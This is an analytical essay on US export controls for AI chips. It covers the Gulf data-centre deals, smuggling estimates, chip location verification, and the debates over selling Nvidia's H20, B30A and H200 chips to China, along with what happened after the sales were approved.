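The economist Tyler Cowen gave the deals qualified support. He would have preferred the data centres to be in America but thought local opposition would stop companies building them there fast enough. Refusing the deals, he thought, might then let China reach superintelligence first, or let someone else use the Gulf's energy. He supposed he would make the deals if he were president, though he had very little confidence in anyone's judgement on the matter, including his own. He also asked who would have final control of the data centres, and whether Saudi Arabia and the UAE would need nuclear weapons to guard them. Mowshowitz thought these were the right questions.

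Administration officials worried that the Gulf states would turn to Chinese suppliers if America refused to sell them chips. Schneider answered that without American chips the Gulf states would have none, because Huawei could make only a fraction of what America was offering. He thought Washington could therefore have demanded much more, including an off-switch controlled by American cloud companies.

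Mowshowitz did not reject the deals outright. He said they were justifiable, from the point of view of competition with China, if all of the following were true:

1. Security is robust, the chips stay under American physical control, and America decides what they compute, keeps its leverage and can count on the Gulf states to remain friends.
2. This was essentially the best deal available.
3. The deals make a major difference to how many chips America or China can put to use, because American companies would otherwise have lacked the money or electricity for most of these chips, or because China has spare chips of its own that it can't deploy.
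4. The partnerships are worth more diplomatically than they appear to be from public information.

This is a very demanding test. Nobody outside the negotiations could know whether the second condition held, and Mowshowitz said geopolitics was not his specialty. Still, his objection depended on facts the government could have supplied. He repeatedly allowed that the unpublished terms might be good, and blamed Sacks for defending the deals in a way that made them look worse.

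The first direct sales approved for Gulf companies were far smaller than the headline figures. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42's one-fifth share of the full campus would be half a million chips, and that limit is about 7% of it. Licensing in stages gives the US government some of the leverage Mowshowitz wanted, because it can see what happens to one batch before approving another.

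### Could an auditor count the racks?

Sacks thought it would be easy to keep the chips out of China. He said modern AI supercomputers are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so an auditor could visit the data centre and count the server racks. Mowshowitz hoped nobody working on the deals believed this, because most of the weight is in the rack and someone could replace the chips with dummies.

Mowshowitz put Sacks's statement to o3, then one of OpenAI's best reasoning models, without naming its source, and o3 answered that the statement was mostly wrong. He then asked how many chips a G42 data centre would probably lose under such a regime, and o3 gave a 90% confidence range of 5% to 50%. G42 was to have 20% of the chips and American companies the other 80%. Assuming the American companies lost none, Mowshowitz calculated that 1% to 10% of all the compute in the UAE would be lost. On a full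 campus, that would be 25,000 to 250,000 B200s.

This is weak evidence, because the range is a language model's guess and assumes that inspectors would only count racks, which Mowshowitz thought unlikely. The model's first answer also included a doubtful legal claim, that export rules treat remote access by restricted users as a violation. Even the diffusion rule had allowed approved companies to rent out chips for inference.

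A smuggling case provides better evidence for his point. Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee cites an investigation by The Information into servers smuggled to China. When the smugglers learned that an inspection was coming, they copied the missing servers' serial numbers and put them on other machines. An inspector who counted those machines would have found nothing wrong. Inspectors are also scarce. Schneider recalled Kevin Wolf, a former head of export controls, telling him in 2022 that the Commerce Department had two people in China to do site visits. The method of checking that Sacks described had already failed elsewhere, although a famous campus full of American companies is harder to rob than an anonymous warehouse.

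Mowshowitz thought remote access was a bigger danger than theft. A Chinese company could rent chips in Abu Dhabi, perhaps through an intermediary, without the chips leaving the data centre. Preventing this requires using records and software to check who the customers are and what they are running. Sriram Krishnan said the deals included rigorous guarantees against both diversion and unauthorised access. Mowshowitz had not seen the terms, so he could not tell how rigorous the guarantees were.

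### How many chips reached China

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of China's training capacity and 6% of its inference capacity. The range is wide because CNAS extrapolated from known cases with a probabilistic model.

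Epoch AI later added up allegations of diverted or missing chips and reached the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. If every allegation is true, smuggled chips made up about a fifth of China's compute, based on Epoch's estimate of what China had bought legally or made itself. The real number could be lower, because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, or higher, because the total leaves out undetected smuggling.

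By either estimate, the controls leaked badly but still kept a great many chips out. G42's 500,000 B200s under the Gulf deals would equal about 1.1 million H100s in arithmetic speed, nearly as much as all the compute Epoch AI thinks China had obtained legally by the end of 2025. A 10% loss from the whole campus would be almost twice the smuggling alleged up to then.

Mowshowitz wrote in May that chips sold to middle-tier countries with suspiciously large orders often ended up serving China, and that Malaysia was the most obvious case, but he gave no figures. CSIS offers a more innocent reason for large orders, since Malaysia was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026. But SemiAnalysis had said in January that the ultimate customer for computing power in Malaysia and Singapore was often ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. If ByteDance rented chips that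 stayed in Malaysia, it got the computing power without smuggling, and estimates of smuggled chips would not count them.

The Justice Department described a more conventional scheme on 8 December 2025, the day Trump approved sales of the H200 to China. Prosecutors in an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper said a smuggling network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, and the paperwork described the chips as ordinary computer parts. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty.

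At around $30,000 each, $160 million would buy a little over 5,000 chips, less than 4% of CNAS's median estimate for a single year. The network also obtained its chips inside the United States, so limits on sales to other countries would not have stopped the purchase. Catching the network required investigators, and Mowshowitz had said in January that the government did not yet fund export enforcement adequately.

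### Checking where a chip is

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have a location verification mechanism before they are exported. The diffusion rule had already suggested a method, in which a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The chip also needs a secret key to sign its replies, or another machine could answer for it.

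Nvidia objected to building controls into its chips. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers and hostile states a way in and destroy trust in American technology. Chinese regulators had summoned the company a few days earlier over suspected tracking features in the H20, so the commercial risk was real. Reber's security argument is stronger against a switch that can disable a chip than against a signed reply that only helps to locate it. In December Nvidia said it had developed optional location software, which might help an honest data centre find stolen chips but which a smuggler would not install.

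A location check would have exposed the copied serial numbers in Allen's example, because the missing servers could not have responded from the right country. It would not stop a Chinese customer from renting chips that stay in place, which Mowshowitz considered the more likely problem.

The government has since shown that it can restrict remote use when it wants to. The export control specialist Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk that the Trump administration was not enforcing the Biden-era controls on exporting AI models, but had sent Anthropic a private letter restricting access to one of the company's models. He said the details were not fully public, and that the letter might cover the model's export, remote access to it, or its use by foreign nationals in the United States.

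## Selling Nvidia chips to China: the H20, the B30A and the H200

Smuggling and Gulf data centres mattered because the US government did not allow direct sales of the best chips to China. That policy weakened during 2025, as the Trump administration considered letting Nvidia sell three chips there. Mowshowitz opposed all three sales.

### Three chips compared

| Chip | Generation | Trillion 8-bit operations a second | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Export-control score |
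|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper | 296 | 4.0 | 2,368 |
| H200 | Hopper | 1,979 | 4.8 | 15,800 |
| B30A | Blackwell | about 2,500 | about 4.0 | about 30,000 |
| H100, for comparison | Hopper | 1,979 | 3.35 | 15,800 |

The B30A was still unreleased during the debate over it. The figures cited for the chip assume it has about half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market*.

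The H20 can do about 15% as much arithmetic per second as the H100, so a training run would need almost seven H20s to replace one H100. But the speed at which a model writes answers depends mainly on memory bandwidth, which is about 19% higher on the H20. That fits SemiAnalysis's 2023 estimate that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference, a figure the Institute for Progress repeated. The H20 loses this advantage while the model is reading a long prompt.

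Mowshowitz often said that the H200 was six times as powerful as the H20. That ratio holds for arithmetic speed, and therefore for training, but the H200's extra memory bandwidth makes it only about 20% faster at generating answers.

The B30A's score is also a little misleading. BIS scores a chip in whichever number format gives the highest result, and the B300 runs three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. Hopper chips such as the H20 can't calculate in 4 bits. The B30A therefore scores more than 12 times as high as the H20, but would be only about eight times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

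### The H20: restricted, released and refused

Mowshowitz put the H20 at the top of *AI #111* because he thought time to stop the sales was running out. Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion worth, or about 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each. The Institute for Progress calculated that these orders would more than double China's stock of H20s. Nvidia had reportedly promised the administration new investment in American data centres, which Mowshowitz called "utter chump change" compared with the orders. He couldn't understand why a government in an all-out trade war with China would allow the one trade he thought it had to restrict.

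BIS had already sent its letter, and Nvidia disclosed the licence requirement within days. Officials cited the risk that the chips would go into Chinese supercomputers. The restriction lasted about three months, until the July reversal.

Mowshowitz disagreed with the reversal, but his view of the chip had softened by October. In April he had described the H20 as "the exact thing most vital to the PRC". In *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China* (2025) he called it "decidedly behind the frontier". The April view was more accurate for inference, because 1.3 million H20s have more total memory bandwidth than a million H200s.

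In August, Trump announced that the government would take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China. Mowshowitz titled that week's roundup "Comically Unconstitutional". Article I of the US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State", and the Supreme Court has applied the ban strictly. In 1998 it struck down a harbour charge on exporters because the amount depended on the value of the cargo rather than the cost of any service. A percentage of revenue has the same problem. The 2018 export control law also bars the government from charging fees for licence applications.

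The administration could answer that Nvidia had agreed to pay, and that a chip shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to China arguably never leaves an American state. Nvidia wanted the sales, so it had little reason to test these arguments in court.

The government seems to have collected little or nothing. Nvidia told investors in late August that officials expected a 15% share but had published no regulation requiring it. In the next quarter the company sold only about $50 million of H20s, so the full share would have been about $7.5 million.

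Sales were so low largely because China didn't want the chips. In September the Chinese government banned its companies from buying them. Mowshowitz thought the ban was lucky for America and attributed it to "an opaque combination of reasons". He thought Beijing did not yet take AGI seriously and may also have been saving face or bargaining. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, was more confident that the ban was a negotiating tactic to get better chips. But Beijing kept restricting Nvidia's chips after Washington offered a much better one, which counts against McGuire's explanation.

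### The B30A

Trump said in August that he might let Nvidia sell China a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30% to 50%. By late October, with Trump about to meet Xi Jinping, the B30A looked like a possible concession.

Halving a chip's performance achieves little if its price also halves, since the buyer can connect twice as many. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that a B30A training cluster would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful B300 cluster. The institute later estimated an extra cost of about 50% for the H200. This difference in cost is the main reason the B30A was the worse chip to sell, even though the H200 has more memory bandwidth. The difference would grow if developers learned to train models in 4-bit arithmetic.

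Mowshowitz argued mostly on the White House's own terms. He said that even if customers became locked into a tech stack, they would be locked into Chinese models running on Nvidia chips, and China could later move those models to Huawei chips. He doubted that the sales would improve the trade balance, because the chips would come from Taiwan and China would use them to develop and export services. He also argued that if China did not want the chips, offering them would gain America nothing in the negotiations.

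Mowshowitz thought it "highly unlikely" that China would refuse, and pointed out that Nvidia's shares had risen 9% on the chance of sales to China. The rise was weak evidence, because other news he listed from the same days could also have moved the price, including Nvidia's expectation of $500 billion in revenue through 2026.

He left his own deeper worry until the end. He thought that if China caught up, whoever built AGI first would do so in extreme haste, and America would be in a worse position to negotiate a deal if it needed one. One European reader replied that the United States already seemed as reckless as a country could be. Another reader had some sympathy with this but still opposed the sale, arguing that China's government was much better able to mobilise the whole country and so would be more dangerous if it decided to race.

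Trump did not sell the B30A. In November he said that nobody but the United States would have the most advanced chips.

### How much of the lead would H200 sales cost?

On 8 December Trump approved sales of the H200 to China. The Council on Foreign Relations said this effectively ended a policy, in place since 2022, of keeping as large a lead over China as possible. Mowshowitz replied in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, stressing that China would not have a better chip of its own before the last quarter of 2027, and would have very few even then.

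Published specifications support him. The H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, and 50% more memory bandwidth. McGuire found that the chips Huawei planned for 2026 would score lower than the 910C. He calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

Mowshowitz relied on the Institute for Progress for estimates of how chip sales would affect the American lead. These estimates, from the Blackwell report and the institute's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), compare how much of the compute made in 2026 each country would get.

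| Scenario for 2026 | American lead |
|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 31 times (21 in 8-bit arithmetic, 49 if American companies use 4-bit) |
| No exports, some smuggling | 11 to 12 times |
| Cautious B30A sales | about 4 times |
| Most aggressive sales of B30As and similar chips | China leads by 1.1 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales, 8-bit arithmetic | 4.0 to 1.3 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales, American companies using 4-bit | 6.7 to 2.1 times |

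The institute expected American companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, with three-quarters of those not sold to China going to American buyers. That gives the United States about 5.2 million, or 31 times the 167,000 that China would make. If smugglers diverted 4% of American production, China would gain another 276,000 and the American lead would fall to about 11 times.

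In the cautious scenario, China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output, matching its share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. In the most aggressive one, other American chip companies sell to China too. For the H200, the institute assumed China would spend the same amount but get only 70% as much training compute, with up to $15 billion in state subsidies.

In October Mowshowitz had quoted a warning that America could go from a 31-fold lead to a slight Chinese lead. That warning compares a scenario with no smuggling to the one with the most extreme sales. Chips were already being smuggled into China, so an 11- or 12-fold American lead is a fairer starting point. The figures also cover only one year's production. The institute put America's existing lead in AI supercomputing capacity at about fivefold.

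Still, even a fall from 11 to 4 would be very large. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued, the outcome depended mostly on whether China got a few hundred thousand H200s or several million. It cited the Institute for Progress's estimate that China would buy more than two million in a year if nothing stopped it.

Nvidia's shares rose only about 1.3% on the announcement and lost half of that gain within a day. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the sales might stay small, perhaps because of Congress, Chinese refusal or the 25% charge, though he acknowledged that investors might have already expected the news.

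But one would expect only a small rise even if the sales were substantial. He cited a CNBC analysis that expected $3.5 billion of revenue a quarter, equivalent to about 117,000 chips at $30,000 each. Nvidia was worth around $4.5 trillion, so a 1.3% rise added nearly $60 billion, or about four years of revenue at that rate.

### Was there a case for selling?

Mowshowitz asked whether anyone could defend selling the H200 to China except by saying that trade is always good, and answered "Essentially no." ITIF, a Washington think tank, did defend it in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). It argued that China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips even if they were worse, so the American ban had been giving Beijing what it wanted. It added that the H200 is from a 2022 generation that Nvidia has since replaced, so selling it would not give away America's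 main advantage.

The second point is weak. According to the Institute for Progress, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025.

The first point is stronger, but ITIF's own evidence counts against it. ITIF cited China's September ban on Nvidia purchases to show how much Beijing cared about its domestic chipmakers. A government willing to impose that ban can let in as many Nvidia chips as it needs and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei, so American sales would not take customers from Huawei.

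Mowshowitz's answer was still too sweeping. There was a reasonable case for a small, capped sale, which would bring in some money and keep some Chinese developers on Nvidia's software without reducing the American lead much. He came close to this position when he wrote that if it was too late to stop the sales, the government must limit the quantity and refuse to release later chips after the same delay.

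### What happened to the H200s

*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* describes the new rule that BIS published on 13 January 2026. Officials would consider each application individually, and China could receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers had received. CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s in the United States, which would allow China about one million.

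The importer pays the government's 25% as a tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan, before they go on to China. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, so this route avoids the most obvious objection to the 15% arrangement.

Congress did not stop the sales. Mowshowitz had some hope for the GAIN AI Act, a Microsoft-backed proposal to make chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China, but Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* reported growing interest in Congress the following month in limiting remote access to chips instead.

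China did much more to limit the numbers. According to the newsletter AI Central, Chinese customs received orders in January to block the H200. But Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* soon cited reports that Beijing had let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy some. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a split between companies that wanted the chips and officials who saw them as an American attempt to make China dependent again.

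By May the US government had approved ten Chinese buyers. In July The Information reported that the Chinese government might allow in fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference. ITIF had not accounted for this kind of selective buying in its argument.

The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

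In early November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, so the official total on the mainland was probably in the tens of thousands. Chinese companies still wanted the chips badly, and the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan.

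An H200 does about 40% as much 8-bit arithmetic as a B300. Under the Institute for Progress's production forecasts, 50,000 H200s would reduce the American lead from 11-fold to about 10.5-fold. If China admitted all 600,000 from Hong Kong, the lead would fall to about sevenfold. Mowshowitz wrote in December that if China somehow refused the chips, the decision would do little harm but also little good, which is roughly what has happened so far.

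On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that licensed sales of Hopper chips to China had reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. At $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, far fewer than the reported stockpile in Hong Kong. Nvidia may have sold some of the rest earlier, or not yet counted them as sales. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

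Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips remained under export controls, so the further releases Mowshowitz feared had not happened. But ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card weak enough to comply with the rules. At list price, those orders were worth over $35 billion, more than twice the value of the H20 orders that had alarmed him in April 2025.
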